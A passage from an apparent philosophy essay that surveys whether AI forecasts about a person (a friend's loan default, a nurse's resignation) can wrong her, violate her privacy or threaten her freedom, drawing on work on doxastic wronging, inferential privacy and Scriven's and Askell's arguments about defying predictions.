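Basu (2021) explains the wrong differently. In *A Tale of Two Doctrines*, she argues that we owe people a different place in our thoughts from the one we give to objects, partly because our self-respect depends on how others think of us. She draws on P. F. Strawson's distinction between two ways of regarding people. Someone who takes the participant stance sees another person as a party to a relationship who is answerable for what she does, and so as someone to thank, resent or forgive. Someone who takes the objective stance sees her as a thing to manage, treat or predict. In one of Basu's examples, a doctor calls a patient "a plant" and tells a medical student to keep her watered. The patient probably can't understand him, but Basu thinks he wrongs her by thinking of her that way.

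If predicting someone meant treating her as an object, any forecast could wrong her, even an accurate one. Basu briefly considers whether a belief could be risky because it is true, as when someone learns private facts about another person, but says she isn't confident that such cases exist.

Crawford doubts that prediction and the participant stance exclude each other. In another standard example, Agnes, a white member of a club with a racist history, assumes that John, who is Black, is an attendant, because most of the Black men there are attendants. She treats him as a statistic, but she would still resent him if he were rude to her. Maya, too, can put the chance that Nora will default at 92% and still be angry with her if she defaults in December, in a way that nobody is angry with a storm that was forecast at 92%.

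Marušić and White make a narrower and more convincing case in *How Can Beliefs Wrong?* (2018). They imagine a remorseful partner who promises not to betray your trust again. You could take their word for it, distrust them, or estimate from their character and situation that there is a 60% chance they will keep the promise. If you rely on that estimate, you are not believing your partner at all. You are treating their words as at most one more piece of evidence, like a symptom. Marušić and White conclude that beliefs, like actions, are ways of relating to people, and that believing a person is different from believing that what she says is probably true.

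This explains why the forecast might offend Nora. Maya looked up the odds instead of taking her word. A favourable forecast might offend her too. If Maya had relied on the assistant's forecast of a 92% chance that Nora *would* repay, she still wouldn't have taken Nora's word for it. Marušić and White also say that we can wrong someone by failing to believe her, whether our own conclusion is true or false. Of the views discussed here, theirs most clearly supports the claim that an accurate belief can wrong someone.

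They don't think every failure to believe someone wrongs that person, though, because on their account we may take people at their word unless we have special reasons for doubt. If Nora never repaid her last four loans from Maya, that is a special reason, and it is hard to see why it would stop being one because a model had added up the debts. If the figure comes mainly from data on strangers with similar spending habits, Nora can more plausibly reply that she is the one who made the promise.

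Their explanation also depends on Nora having given her word, but she never promised the hospital that she would stay. Her own assistant therefore wasn't disregarding her word when it predicted in March that she would resign.

### How the believer reached the conclusion

Crawford thinks Basu and Schroeder misidentify what wrongs a person, because two people can believe the same thing about someone even though only one of them wrongs him. Suppose Bert, who has never been in such a club, also takes John for an attendant, but only because John is wearing a tuxedo and Bert thinks only staff wear them. Bert has made a mistake, but he hasn't wronged John as Agnes has.

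According to Crawford, whether a belief wrongs someone depends on the principle behind the inference. The idea comes from T. M. Scanlon's moral theory, in which we must be able to justify our conduct to others by principles they couldn't reasonably reject. On this view, a belief wrongs someone if her objections to the principle it rests on are strong and outweigh other people's objections to the alternatives. If members generally inferred people's jobs from their race, John would find it hard to be recognized as an equal, while Agnes would lose very little by looking for better evidence first.

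The wine stain case is harder to judge. The husband can object that his wife gave one stain more weight than months of sobriety. But she may have lived through earlier relapses, and if she can't draw conclusions from signs like this, she may not notice when he needs help. Crawford thinks philosophers' usual version of the case has too little detail for a verdict.

In the loan case, the principle might allow a lender to conclude that a friend will break a promise whenever a reliable model puts the chance above 90%. Nora could object that if everyone followed this principle, nobody would rely on promises from people with bad records, and those people would lose one of the main ways of showing that they have changed. Maya could answer that she can't afford to lose $2,000 and that she would otherwise have to ignore her best evidence. The friendship and the size of the loan both affect whose objection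 is stronger.

The data used for the forecast also matters. If the assistant had worked from Nora's age and occupation, she could complain much as John does. A forecast with high individual lift avoids that complaint, but she still couldn't prove the forecast wrong before others relied on it.

### The case against doxastic wronging

Enoch and Spectre, in *There Is No Such Thing As Doxastic Wrongdoing*, accept that the husband's hurt is natural but deny that his wife's belief wrongs him. They ask us to imagine that she doesn't conclude he is drinking again, but that smelling the wine raises her estimate of the chance from 10% to 80%. He would be offended in much the same way. But if the evidence supports 80%, she could avoid offending him only by misjudging that evidence.

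To prevent this kind of conflict between morality and good reasoning, Basu and Schroeder (2019) proposed that high moral stakes raise the amount of evidence a belief requires, so that any belief that wrongs someone is also unjustified. Enoch and Spectre reply that this works, at best, for outright beliefs. A higher bar might stop Maya from concluding that Nora will default, but it can't lower her estimate from 92% to 60%. And if friendship requires a lower estimate, Maya has to tell herself something like "The evidence says she almost certainly won't repay, but I'm confident that she will." People probably can't sincerely think that.

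Enoch and Spectre trace the feeling of having been wronged to two other things. People have duties close to belief, such as hearing someone out or looking for an innocent explanation, and the wife may have neglected them. The husband also wants her to look hard at the evidence and find that it clears him, which she can't do if it doesn't. They compare this to wanting someone to find you attractive, which can matter enormously to you even though the other person does nothing wrong if they don't. On this account, Maya doesn't owe Nora a different number, though she may owe her a conversation about money.

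Quanbeck accepts part of the objection but still defends doxastic wronging. On this view, outright beliefs can wrong people in themselves but degrees of confidence can't, because someone who believes something treats the question as settled, and a belief can amount to blame. In an example from the philosopher Lara Buchak, your phone disappears from a room where only Jake and Barbara were sitting. If men are ten times as likely as women to steal phones, the chance that Jake took it is about 91%, but you shouldn't blame him on that basis. If men and women are equally likely to steal, and a witness who is right 90% of the time says Jake did it, you may blame him, although the probability is slightly lower.

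So Maya doesn't wrong Nora if she reads "92%" and keeps an open mind, but she may wrong her if she treats the matter as settled too soon. On this view, a system that reports probabilities is less objectionable than one that labels everyone above 90% "will default", even if both use the same model.

In *How (Not) To Wrong Others with Our Thoughts*, Bratu objects on moral grounds to a duty not to hold certain beliefs. Such a duty restricts freedom of thought, and it binds people only if we can justify it to them, which Bratu thinks we can't. A belief may still harm someone who doesn't want others to think of her that way, but not every harm is a wrong. This objection applies better to Maya's beliefs than to her assistant's forecasts. A rule against computing certain forecasts may restrict what people can learn, but it doesn't restrict anyone's freedom of thought unless AI systems have a claim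 to that freedom too.

### Whether a model's output is a belief

In *Toward an Ethics of AI Belief*, Ma and Valton (2023) hold that a system believes something, roughly, if it is disposed to reason and act as though it were true. They count outputs such as "C is highly likely to default on a loan" as "predictive beliefs", and consider them among the most belief-like states that AI systems have. They are willing to say "belief-like states" for readers who find "belief" too strong, and think this would change little in their argument.

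There is some evidence that language models have states of this sort. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave a range of models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening for kidney disease, games in which players must identify a hidden werewolf, and the results of social science experiments. For every case they asked for 16 different responses, including probabilities, decisions and bets. They used some of the responses to infer a single number for each case, the model's supposed degree of belief, and then used that number to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions put responses in the right order roughly 80 to 95% of the time. Weaker models were much less consistent. So when a capable model gives a probability of 92%, the figure probably reflects something that would also shape its advice about the loan. Smolin and Wilder don't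 claim to settle whether this is what belief really is.

Consistency also bears on whether an AI system has beliefs at all. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that wrong answers alone don't show that a system lacks beliefs, since people give them too, but that a system which makes different judgments at different times may have no stable belief. If the assistant gave Nora 92% on Monday and 40% on Tuesday, with no new information, it would have no settled view of her that she could resent.

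Ma and Valton's definition also creates a problem for anyone who thinks that a prediction can wrong someone even if nobody acts on it or reveals it, because the more a prediction is cut off from use, the less it resembles a belief. Suppose the assistant keeps the 92% and would take it into account if Maya asked about a second loan. The figure then works rather like an opinion that a person keeps to herself. But if it sits in a file that no program reads, it doesn't dispose the assistant to do anything.

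### Who would be wronging her

Even if the assistant has beliefs, it may not be able to wrong Nora by having them. She gave her word to Maya, not to Maya's software. Strawson's participant stance consists of attitudes such as gratitude and resentment, and a system that can't have them isn't withholding anything from her when it calculates the odds. The case might be different if Nora told an assistant she had used for six years that she had decided to stay at the hospital, and it still put the chance of her leaving at 70%. She might well feel that it didn't believe her, but it isn't clear that she could be entitled to trust from something that can't trust anyone.

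Ma and Valton disagree about whether a score alone can wrong someone. Their main example is COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk that defendants will reoffend. It gave Brisha Borden, a Black woman with four juvenile misdemeanours, a risk score of 8, and Vernon Prater, a white man who had committed two armed robberies and attempted a third, a score of 3. One author thinks the score by itself wronged Borden, while the other doesn't share that intuition about a score that nobody acts on or makes known. Their complaint is about a biased forecast, so even the first author's intuition doesn't show that an accurate forecast wrongs anybody.

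They also ask who would be responsible: the program, the people who developed or deployed it, or a judge who saw the score and believed it. A judge who accepts the score has an ordinary human belief, and so does Maya if she concludes that Nora won't repay. Everything philosophers say about the wife and the wine stain applies directly to the judge and Maya, and it makes little difference that the evidence came from a machine.

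Maya may have wronged Nora even earlier, by asking. Quanbeck discusses another of Buchak's examples, in which a man finds an envelope that he knows contains evidence about whether his wife has been faithful. If he opens it, he shows a lack of faith in her, whatever is inside. By the same reasoning, Maya lets Nora down if she hears Nora's promise and then asks the assistant for the odds, even if the answer is 3%. If the assistant volunteered the figure, Maya wouldn't have gone looking for evidence. The accuracy of the forecast doesn't make things worse in either case.

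The developers probably have no beliefs about Nora and may not know she exists. But they built a system that forecasts whether particular people will keep their promises. Building it is an action, and an action can wrong someone even if Enoch and Spectre are right about beliefs. Crawford's test could be extended from inferences to products by considering whether people like Nora have stronger objections to a rule that allows such forecasts than others have to a rule that forbids them.

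In the resignation case, nobody asked for or read the forecast, so no person formed a belief about Nora because of it. If anyone wronged her, it was whoever set up the assistant to make such calculations. Her objection would then have to be to the calculation itself, for instance that it exposed something private or gave somebody power over her.

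## Does inferring a private fact violate privacy?

Suppose Nora has signed a contract with another hospital and locked it in a safe at home. Her manager could find out by pointing an X-ray device at the safe from the street. He could also infer it by running a model on her shift swaps, leave requests and public posts, all of which he sees in his ordinary work. The X-ray would plainly violate her privacy, but philosophers disagree about whether the inference would.

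### The symmetry thesis

In *Don't Look*, a dissertation on the ethics of privacy, Munch (2021) argues that inferring a private fact with a statistical model can be just as objectionable as observing it directly, for example with an X-ray. According to this symmetry thesis, the difference between the two methods doesn't necessarily matter morally if they give about equally strong evidence of the same fact.

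Many people would expect the kind of evidence to matter. An X-ray image is individual evidence because it depends on what is in this particular safe. If the safe were empty, the image would show that. The model's evidence is statistical. Most nurses who swap shifts the way Nora does are about to leave, so she probably is too. If she were swapping shifts to look after her mother, the model's prediction would be the same. Convicting someone on statistics alone seems wrong to many people, and some philosophers think that statistical evidence, as in the case of the stolen phone, can justify high confidence but not outright belief.

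Munch replies by asking why it is wrong to violate someone's privacy, and whether those reasons depend on certainty. One reason is that people may misuse what they find out. A manager who would stop training Nora after seeing her contract would probably also stop if he were 85% sure that it existed, and people often treat others worse on much weaker evidence. If the right to privacy protects Nora against that risk, it should also limit how confident other people may become about her affairs, a protection Munch calls credal privacy.

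The thesis applies only if the evidence is about equally strong, and often it isn't. In the earlier example based on Facebook likes, nearly two thirds of the men a model picked out as gay would have been straight, so its predictions are much weaker evidence than an X-ray. Munch also leaves open which inferences violate privacy, and claims only that an inference isn't excused because it is statistical.

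Two hypothetical cases test whether anything else separates the two kinds of evidence. In one, somebody watches a man in his bathroom through a hidden camera, but steam from the shower blurs the picture. In the other, somebody has noticed only mundane things about the man and uses an algorithm to predict exactly what he is doing in the bathroom. The probative value, or how strongly the evidence supports the conclusion, is about 0.85 in both cases. Most people would still rather be predicted than filmed. The philosopher Thomas Nagel wrote that naked exposure is "disqualifying" even if nobody disapproves of what they see.

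But the camera may seem worse because it produces a picture, not because its evidence is individual. If the algorithm turned its prediction into a fake video that viewers could hardly tell from a real one, that would be about as bad as the camera, although the evidence would still be statistical. Similarly, a magazine that describes a photograph of a celebrity on the toilet exposes him less than one that prints it, although both rely on the same evidence. This is a good defence of the symmetry thesis, but it also means that most forecasts, like the number in Nora's file, lack what makes the camera so objectionable, because they don't show anyone a picture.

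### The Inference Principle

In *Inferences and the Right to Privacy*, Mainz (2022) defends the Inference Principle, which holds that someone who has obtained information legitimately can infer anything from it without violating anyone's right to privacy. On this view, the manager may run his model.

In Mainz's first example, Smith tells Tom, a doctor, that he is on dialysis. Smith doesn't want Tom to know that his kidneys are failing, and doesn't realise that people need dialysis only when they are. Tom works it out immediately. In the second example, Jones often bores his neighbour Tim with technical details about his pickup truck. Tim, a data scientist, trains a model on public data and discovers that owners of this type of truck are very likely to vote Republican. Jones does, and has tried to hide it. Mainz thinks that neither Tom nor Tim has violated anyone's privacy.

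The reasoning comes from Robert Nozick's theory of justice, which holds that a distribution of goods is just if it arose from a just starting point through just steps, such as gifts and sales, however unequal the result. Mainz argues that an inference is likewise unobjectionable if every step leading to it was. Tim was entitled to listen to Jones, use public data and do the arithmetic, so it is hard to see which step could have violated anyone's privacy. The manager with the X-ray device did wrong at the first step, because he had no right to look inside the safe.

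Mainz and Munch disagree about what the right to privacy protects. For Mainz, the right concerns how someone got the information, while Munch's argument depends on what they could do with it. Mainz can still condemn much commercial profiling, because he accepts that companies often collect the underlying data illegitimately.

The principle is weakest where people can't foresee what their data will reveal. Mainz replies that, on some theories of consent, permission depends on what a person communicates, so someone can give it without meaning to. Mainz adds that many people now know companies draw inferences from what they share online, so they should be careful.

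Neither reply helps much with Jones. Someone who accidentally agrees to something in a foreign language could have learned the language, but nobody could have told Jones what his truck revealed before Tim trained the model. People can also know that companies make inferences without knowing which ones they will make. Nora wrote her messages six years ago, before the AI models that can now interpret them existed.

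Mainz concedes in a footnote that Tom might have obtained the information by deception if he had asked Smith about dialysis knowing what the answer would reveal, and knowing that Smith didn't realise this and would mind. In that case the principle wouldn't apply. This concession matters more than either reply, because a company is in much the same position if it collects likes in order to infer things its users would prefer to hide, and knows they don't realise this. The Inference Principle is therefore a better defence for curious neighbours than for companies whose business depends on their users' ignorance.

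Mainz also borrows the logicians' idea that information is "closed under entailment", and concludes that people who waive their privacy over some information also waive it over whatever follows from it. That fits Smith, whose dialysis guarantees that his kidneys are failing. But Jones's truck doesn't guarantee anything about his vote, since even if nine in ten owners of the truck vote Republican, Jones may not. In *The Moral Significance of Privacy Dependencies*, Munch and Mainz distinguish inferences that preserve truth from those that don't. Mainz's argument from innocent steps works for both kinds, but it is much harder to believe that Jones waived his privacy over his vote by talking about his truck.

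### Sherlock Holmes at the party

Rumbold and Wilson (2018), in *Privacy Rights and Public Information*, argue that people can't waive a right by accident. A driver who absent-mindedly leaves the keys in the car still owns the car. Similarly, they argue, people who make information public keep their right to privacy over what others can infer from it, if they didn't know the inference was possible and wouldn't have wanted to reveal what it shows.

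In Rumbold and Wilson's main example, an actress called Annabel posts her DNA online to promote medical research, without realising that it reveals a rare genetic disorder. A researcher discovers the disorder and tells the newspapers. Most people would agree that he wrongs her. They then imagine that Annabel meets Sherlock Holmes at a party, and he deduces the disorder from the stories she tells. They accept the counterintuitive conclusion that Holmes infringes her right to privacy if he makes any effort to work it out, even if he never tells anyone.

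They qualify the conclusion in three ways. Holmes has no duty to avoid an inference he can't help making. The duty covers only information he has reason to think Annabel wants to keep private. And infringing a right can be justified, as when a detective looks into a suspect's private life.

Mainz thinks the view still demands too much. If Tim knows what he would infer from the truck and that he couldn't help inferring it, he would have to look away when Jones drives home, or put his fingers in his ears when Jones starts talking. If he couldn't yet reason well enough to make the inference, he might have a duty not to take a logic course.

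Like Bratu's appeal to freedom of thought, these objections have much less force against a duty about software. Tim can easily avoid running the model on Jones, even though he can't stop himself from thinking. In 2014 the Samaritans, a suicide-prevention charity, launched an app called Radar that scanned public tweets and alerted people when someone they followed seemed to be in distress. The charity said that privacy wasn't an issue because the tweets were public. After protests, it took the app offline permanently, nine days after the launch. Whether or not that was the right decision, it didn't require anyone to stop thinking. Rumbold and Wilson would allow a program that detects flu from tweets, since few people treat flu as a secret, but not one that detects suicidal thoughts.

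Powell (2025), in *Privacy*, suggests that philosophers rely too heavily on thought experiments and intuitions when they define the right to privacy. The Holmes case supports this complaint because Holmes deliberately sets out to reach his conclusion, whereas software can reach a conclusion that nobody set out to reach.

### Is acquiring information something people do?

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu go further than Mainz and deny that there is any moral right to privacy. They argue that such a right would have to be a right that other people not acquire true beliefs about us. But acquiring a belief, in their view, is something that happens to a person, like feeling afraid, rather than an action, and people can't have a duty to avoid what they don't control. They add that an all-knowing God would know everybody's secrets without wronging anyone. They think people can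 still do wrong in how they get the information, for instance by breaking into a house, or in what they do with it afterwards, such as blackmail.

They discuss someone who comes across a person lying naked in the street. Seeing the person for a moment violates no right, and they doubt that a right could arise merely because time passes. Lundgren (2021), in *Extending Actions Temporally Can Violate a Right to Privacy*, objects that anyone who keeps looking acquires more true beliefs, which by their own definition could violate a right to privacy. They reply that continuing to look is an action and may well be wrong, but that learning more as a result is not.

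This reply answers Lundgren, but it also limits what their argument can excuse. Running a model on Nora's shift swaps is an action, just like continuing to look, because somebody chooses the data, decides what to predict and starts the program. The manager may not be able to help believing the result when he reads it, but he could have chosen not to run the model.

Persson and Savulescu could answer that running a program on one's own computer doesn't interfere with Nora's body or property, the rights over which they take to protect her secrets in practice. But that would be a different argument, which depends on whether Nora has other rights and not on the claim that people don't control what they come to believe. That claim also doesn't apply to the assistant's unread forecast, since nobody acquired a belief from it.

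### Predicting people from other people's data

Jones told Tim about his truck himself, whereas *Predictive privacy* (Mühlhoff, 2021) addresses predictions that depend mainly on what other people have disclosed. On this account, a system violates someone's predictive privacy when it uses data from many other people to predict sensitive information about her against her will or without her knowledge, and the predictions lead to decisions that affect somebody's well-being or freedom.

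Mühlhoff's *Predictive privacy* (2023) illustrates the problem with the example of Facebook, which has more than two billion users. Even if only a small percentage of them state their sexual orientation, that is several million people. The company could train a model on their data to predict orientation from likes, then apply it to everyone else, including users who deliberately left that field blank.

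Mühlhoff describes a model that is trained on data from many people, then uses data about one person to estimate something unknown about that person. Nora can influence the data about herself, which might be only a few likes or purchases. But she has almost no influence on the training data, since removing one person from millions of examples barely changes the model. Refusing consent therefore can't protect her, because the people who are willing to disclose a fact make it possible to predict that fact about everyone else.

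The usual safeguards don't solve this problem, because they are designed to protect existing records from theft and re-identification. In the late 1990s, for example, Massachusetts released anonymised hospital data on about 135,000 state employees and their dependants, and the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney identified the governor's record. A predictive model, however, can estimate a fact that nobody has ever recorded, and it can learn to do so from data that is truly anonymous. Even differential privacy, a technique that limits what a model reveals about any one contributor, doesn't prevent the model from learning the general pattern. Mühlhoff also argues that European data protection law leaves anonymised data and the models built from it largely unregulated.

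Mainz considers a similar case, in which Facebook infers a woman's politics from those of her friends, even though she has no account. He sees no violation of her privacy, because people make such guesses about their acquaintances all the time. Facebook might still wrong her through how it uses the inference, or because it learned who her friends are when they uploaded their phone contacts without asking her.

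Mühlhoff concludes that everyone has a duty to ensure that the data they share doesn't harm others. Munch and Mainz give reasons to doubt this. They imagine that Peter posts online about his genetic risk of heart disease, which reveals that his identical twin, Carl, has it too. Carl has a real grievance, but they think such a case is special. They argue that a right is justified only if the people who must respect it can find out the facts that determine their duties. Peter can easily foresee what his post will reveal about Carl, but someone who posts a photograph of her car can't foresee what a model will learn from millions of such photographs. The developer who trains the model is much better placed to know, so it makes more sense for the developer to have the duty.

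The same consideration counts against the Inference Principle. If it would be unfair to give people duties that depend on facts they can't discover, it also seems unfair to say they have given up a right because of such facts. Mainz could reply that Jones never had a right against inferences, so he had nothing to give up. But then the examples in which people knowingly share information offer little support for the principle.

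According to Mühlhoff, even an inaccurate prediction can violate predictive privacy. He sees the main ethical problem as the "prediction gap", which means moving from a statistic about a population to a bet on one person and then treating her accordingly. If the hospital passes over Nora for training because many nurses of her age leave, it may violate her predictive privacy even though it has used almost no information specific to her. A cap on individual lift would allow that prediction, so it would do little about this problem. It might even encourage it if the hospital fell back on cruder predictions based on groups.

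### The inquiry account

Nobody opened Nora's file, so the forecast in it raises a puzzle for anyone who thinks that people lose privacy only when somebody learns something about them. In *Why the NSA didn't diminish your privacy*, Munch tries to explain how a person's right to privacy can be violated while her privacy remains intact. The title refers to the US National Security Agency's mass collection of phone and internet data, most of which no one ever looked at.

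Munch's answer is that every violation of the right to privacy is an instance of inquiry. To inquire is to want the answer to a question and to take steps towards finding it. Gathering evidence is one such step, and making inferences is another. Three cases show how this works:

- Someone hides a camera in a man's house but never watches the footage. He has begun an inquiry, so he can violate the man's right.
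- Someone reads a woman's diary but reasons so badly that she forms only false beliefs. She too has inquired, although she has learned nothing.
- Someone buys an X-ray device to spy on a neighbour but never uses it. She has acquired the means to inquire without inquiring, so she hasn't violated the neighbour's right.

The difference between having a device and using it closely matches the difference between being able to predict something and predicting it. An assistant that could predict Nora's resignation but hasn't done so is like the unused X-ray device. Once it makes the prediction and saves the result, it is more like the unwatched camera. It is doubtful that the assistant wants to know anything, but Munch allows for accidental violations, such as when a man playing with an X-ray machine aims it at a neighbour's wall without trying to find anything out. Taking steps that could form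 part of an inquiry is enough.

But inquiry is only a necessary condition for violating privacy. Asking Nora how her day was is also an inquiry, and it doesn't violate her privacy. So the account can show that an AI system hasn't violated privacy if it has never made a prediction, but it can't show that making one is wrong.

*Inquiry, the Alignment Challenge, the Risk View, and the Right to Privacy* (Lundgren, 2026) rejects the account and argues that the puzzle has a simpler solution that isn't specific to privacy. An action can violate someone's right if it creates a substantial risk to what the right protects, much as a drunk driver wrongs other people on the road even if he gets home without hitting anyone. On this view, the hidden camera is wrong because someone might watch the footage. Munch objects that the bad reasoner seems to violate the diarist's right even if the reasoner has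 almost no chance of learning anything true.

The two views imply different precautions. If the violation is the risk, encrypting Nora's forecast or deleting it within seconds could remove most of the problem, while a very capable assistant with poor security might violate her right to privacy before predicting anything. Good security can't prevent the violation if it is the inquiry itself, because the calculation has already taken place.

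### Forecasts of what has not happened yet

In the original case, Nora had no signed contract to hide in March and had not even decided to resign. If people lose privacy only when someone learns a fact about them, a forecast made then may not have violated her privacy, because there may not yet have been any fact about her resignation to learn.

A forecast can also reveal things about a person's present life. If the manager is told that Nora has a 5% chance of leaving, the average for the hospital's nurses, he learns nothing specific to her, but if the figure is 50%, he learns that something sets her apart from her colleagues. Perhaps she is unhappy or has been reading job adverts. How much a forecast reveals about her present life is therefore closely related to its individual lift. This is the best privacy argument for a cap, although it doesn't apply if the manager already knows whatever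 sets her apart.

The symmetry thesis is harder to apply to future acts, because no device can observe now what Nora will do in June. The nearest equivalent would be reading her diary, which contains her present doubts but not her later decision. Munch's reasons for the thesis apply to forecasts more easily than the comparison does, since a manager can misuse a forecast in the same way as a discovery. For Mainz, the timing makes no difference, because the assistant may forecast anything from messages it obtained legitimately. But Nora gave it access so that it could sort her mail. If its makers knew that it would also forecast her career, and that she would mind, Mainz's exception for deception might apply.

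Rumbold and Wilson limit the right to privacy to information about people's actions and history. They exclude judgements about character, such as whether someone is wise or morally upstanding, because these aren't private information that a person can choose to disclose. A forecast can involve both. Their view would protect doubts about her job that Nora was hiding from the hospital, but probably not the judgement that she tends to leave jobs. It couldn't protect her decision to leave, because she hadn't made it yet and so couldn't have been hiding it.

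Mühlhoff's account explicitly covers future acts, because it concerns bets on individuals, whether the event is past or future. The 2021 definition requires that a decision follow the prediction, and leaves open whether a prediction alone could also violate predictive privacy. The 2023 definition requires only that the prediction *could* result in unequal treatment. If the hospital could open a forecast but never did, the forecast would meet only the 2023 definition.

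On the inquiry account, the calculation counts as a step towards answering a question about Nora, even if the answer isn't settled yet. On Lundgren's account, the calculation matters only if someone might open the file and learn about her present life from it. Neither account explains why Nora might mind that in March the assistant had a good idea of what she would do in June, while she had none. She might mind this even if the forecast revealed none of her secrets.

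## Does being predictable make a person less free?

Nora might mind that the assistant predicted in March what she would choose in June, because the forecast seems to threaten her freedom. It may have taken away her free choice, or revealed that she never had one. Or she may have been free all along, and the assistant failed to respect her ability to surprise people. Someone could accept any one of these complaints and reject the others.

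### Knowing without interfering

A fifteen-year-old asked the website AskPhilosophers whether a theory of everything that predicted human behaviour would destroy our ideas about free will. The philosopher Peter Lipton (2005) replied that predictability in itself is no special threat to free will. He argued that someone who knows him well enough to predict his every move, but doesn't use that knowledge to influence him, is not interfering with him.

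This is a good answer to the complaint that the forecast took away Nora's freedom. If someone had deleted the file in April, she would still have weighed the same hours and pay and resigned in June. The answer doesn't cover a manager who reads the forecast and stops training her, because he does interfere.

The complaint that prediction reveals a lack of freedom raises an older problem, which Lipton also describes. If everything has a cause, the causes of Nora's resignation go back to before she was born, and it is hard to see how she could have been free. If some of her actions have no cause, they seem random rather than free. Philosophers disagree about how to escape this dilemma, but it arises whether or not anyone predicts anything. An accurate forecast might be some evidence that Nora's actions have causes, but hardly anyone doubted that her hours and pay affected her decision. A forecast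 that gives her a 50% chance of leaving doesn't show that they determined it.

People also routinely hold each other responsible for predictable behaviour. White, in *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning*, imagines a friend who comes into a large sum of money and says he will probably gamble it away at the racetrack. He agrees that home repairs would be a better use for it, but says that anyone who knows him would make the same prediction. The prediction may well be right, but his attitude is wrong, because he treats his own conduct as something to speculate about when it is his to decide. If he did gamble the money away, the fact that all his friends had predicted it would not excuse him.

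The difference between deciding and predicting also helps explain why the assistant could predict Nora's decision before she could. In *Self-Prediction*, Oldenquist (1967) reports an argument that nobody can know what she will decide before she decides it. If Nora already knew in March that she would try to leave, either she had made up her mind or she thought the matter was out of her control, and in both cases she would have nothing left to decide. The argument doesn't apply to other people's predictions. A sister who has listened to Nora complain all winter may guess the outcome before she does, without making Nora any less free.

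### Defying the forecast

If the assistant had told Nora in March that she would resign, she could have stayed at the hospital just to prove it wrong. Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, turned this thought into a proof. Imagine a predictor who has to work out which of several options Nora will choose. The proof makes three assumptions:

- Nora chooses rationally between at least two options, and she is able to take any of them.
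- She wants to prove the predictor wrong more than she prefers any option to another. If one restaurant is worth 10 to her and another is worth 7, proving the predictor wrong must be worth more than 3.
- She knows what information the predictor has, and she has the time and computing power to work out what it implies.

Suppose the predictor's information implies that Nora will choose the first restaurant. She can work this out too, so she goes to the second, and the forecast is false. The same thing happens if the information implies that she will choose the second. So the information either contains a mistake or doesn't imply any forecast of her choice.

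A person can prove a prediction wrong even if the predictor never announces it. In one of Scriven's examples, an insurer turns down a driver with a terrible record. The driver infers that the insurer expects another accident, takes more care, and proves the insurer wrong. Someone who suspects that a forecast exists but can't work out what it is can choose between two options by tossing a coin, which leaves the predictor with a 50% chance of being right.

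But the proof doesn't cover a secret forecast if the person doesn't know what data it used or can't repeat the calculation. Nora has her own messages, but she can't run the assistant's model in her head, and she doesn't know that it has made a forecast. Defiance therefore protects people least when the predictor keeps its forecast secret. Scriven accepts that the proof has this limit, and advises a predictor with secret data about someone not to use it until there is a lot to gain, because using it may reveal it.

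One objection to the proof is that if we knew everything about a person, she would have to do what we predicted. Scriven answers with an experiment on himself. Someone announces whether he will turn his head left or right, and he does the opposite. Even if the announcements are guesses, each has a one in two chance of matching what an all-knowing predictor would have said. After ten rounds, the chance that none of the announcements matched is 1 in 1,024, so he has almost certainly done the opposite of what that predictor would have said at least once.

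Being able to defy a prediction doesn't prove that a person has free will in any deeper sense. Oldenquist describes a machine that can do only two things, x and y. It does y when given a card predicting x, and x when given a card predicting y. Nobody can give it a correct prediction, but nobody would think it has free will. Scriven agrees that a computer could be programmed to defy forecasts. He mainly concludes that an action can have causes, and be fully explained afterwards, even if nobody could have predicted it.

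The philosopher Amanda Askell describes the conflict more generally in *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019). A machine predicts people's actions with 99% accuracy, including those of a rebellious man called Bob, as long as he hasn't seen its forecast. Then the researchers decide to show it to him. If the machine gives an action a probability of 50% or more, Bob doesn't do it, and if it gives less than 50%, he does. Askell shows that three assumptions can't all be true:

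- **Prediction:** some process accurately predicts the outcome of every process.
- **Rebellion:** some process always does something other than what it is told it will do.
- **Co-implementation:** the rebellious process can actually run with the predictor's forecast as its input.

Philosophers usually respond to the puzzle of the time traveller who sets out to kill his own grandfather by denying that he can succeed, since something must stop him. Computer scientists respond to a similar puzzle by denying that prediction is always possible, because no program can tell, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop running. In Bob's case, it is hard to believe that he couldn't defy somebody else's forecast, or that the machine would break down every time he tried to look at the forecast. The remaining option is to deny that the machine can always predict what he will do. Askell suggests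 that this might not be very worrying, since the forecast is itself one of the causes of what Bob does.

Most people aren't like Bob, though, and a forecaster can sometimes allow for how hearing the forecast will affect them. Suppose Nora's chance of leaving would be 70% if the assistant forecast 0%, and would fall by 4 points for every 10 points added to the forecast. The assistant could then tell her "50%" and be right, since 70 − 20 = 50. Scriven discusses a similar result by Herbert Simon about published election polls. He objects that it can fail when behaviour changes suddenly at a threshold, for example if supporters desert a candidate as soon as the polls put him ahead. Bob has a threshold like this at 50%, so no number the machine shows him can be accurate.

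The number in Nora's file was a forecast of what she would do if nobody told her about it. It could be accurate even though she was able to stay. If we worry that forecasts fix people's futures, showing people the forecasts about them may protect their freedom better than making the forecasts less accurate. But that would help only those who feel able to defy a forecast. In Naito and Shirado's experiments, some people gave up money only because they believed in a predictor.

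### What people think about perfect prediction

Some scientists argue that free will would be an illusion if brain scans could predict every decision. Nahmias, Shepard and Reuter (2014), in *It's OK if 'my brain made me do it'*, tested whether most people agree. In the first experiment, participants read about future neuroscientists who could predict decisions perfectly from earlier brain activity. In one version, the neuroscientists could also manipulate the decisions. The second experiment put more emphasis on the mind being physical, while the third replaced the scanners with mind-readers and suggested that the mind isn't physical. In all three experiments, most participants thought that free will and responsibility survived perfect prediction, but not manipulation.

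*A Naturalistic Vision of Free Will*, by Nahmias and Thompson, describes a related study of students at Georgia State University. The students read about Jill, who agrees to wear a brain scanner for a month. The scientists can't influence her, but they always know what she will decide before she does, including how she will vote for Governor. When she tries to trick them by changing her mind at the last second, they predict that too. Of the 122 students whose answers counted, 91% agreed that Jill voted of her own free will, and 90% that she was responsible for her vote. Only 12% agreed that people would have no free will if such technology existed.

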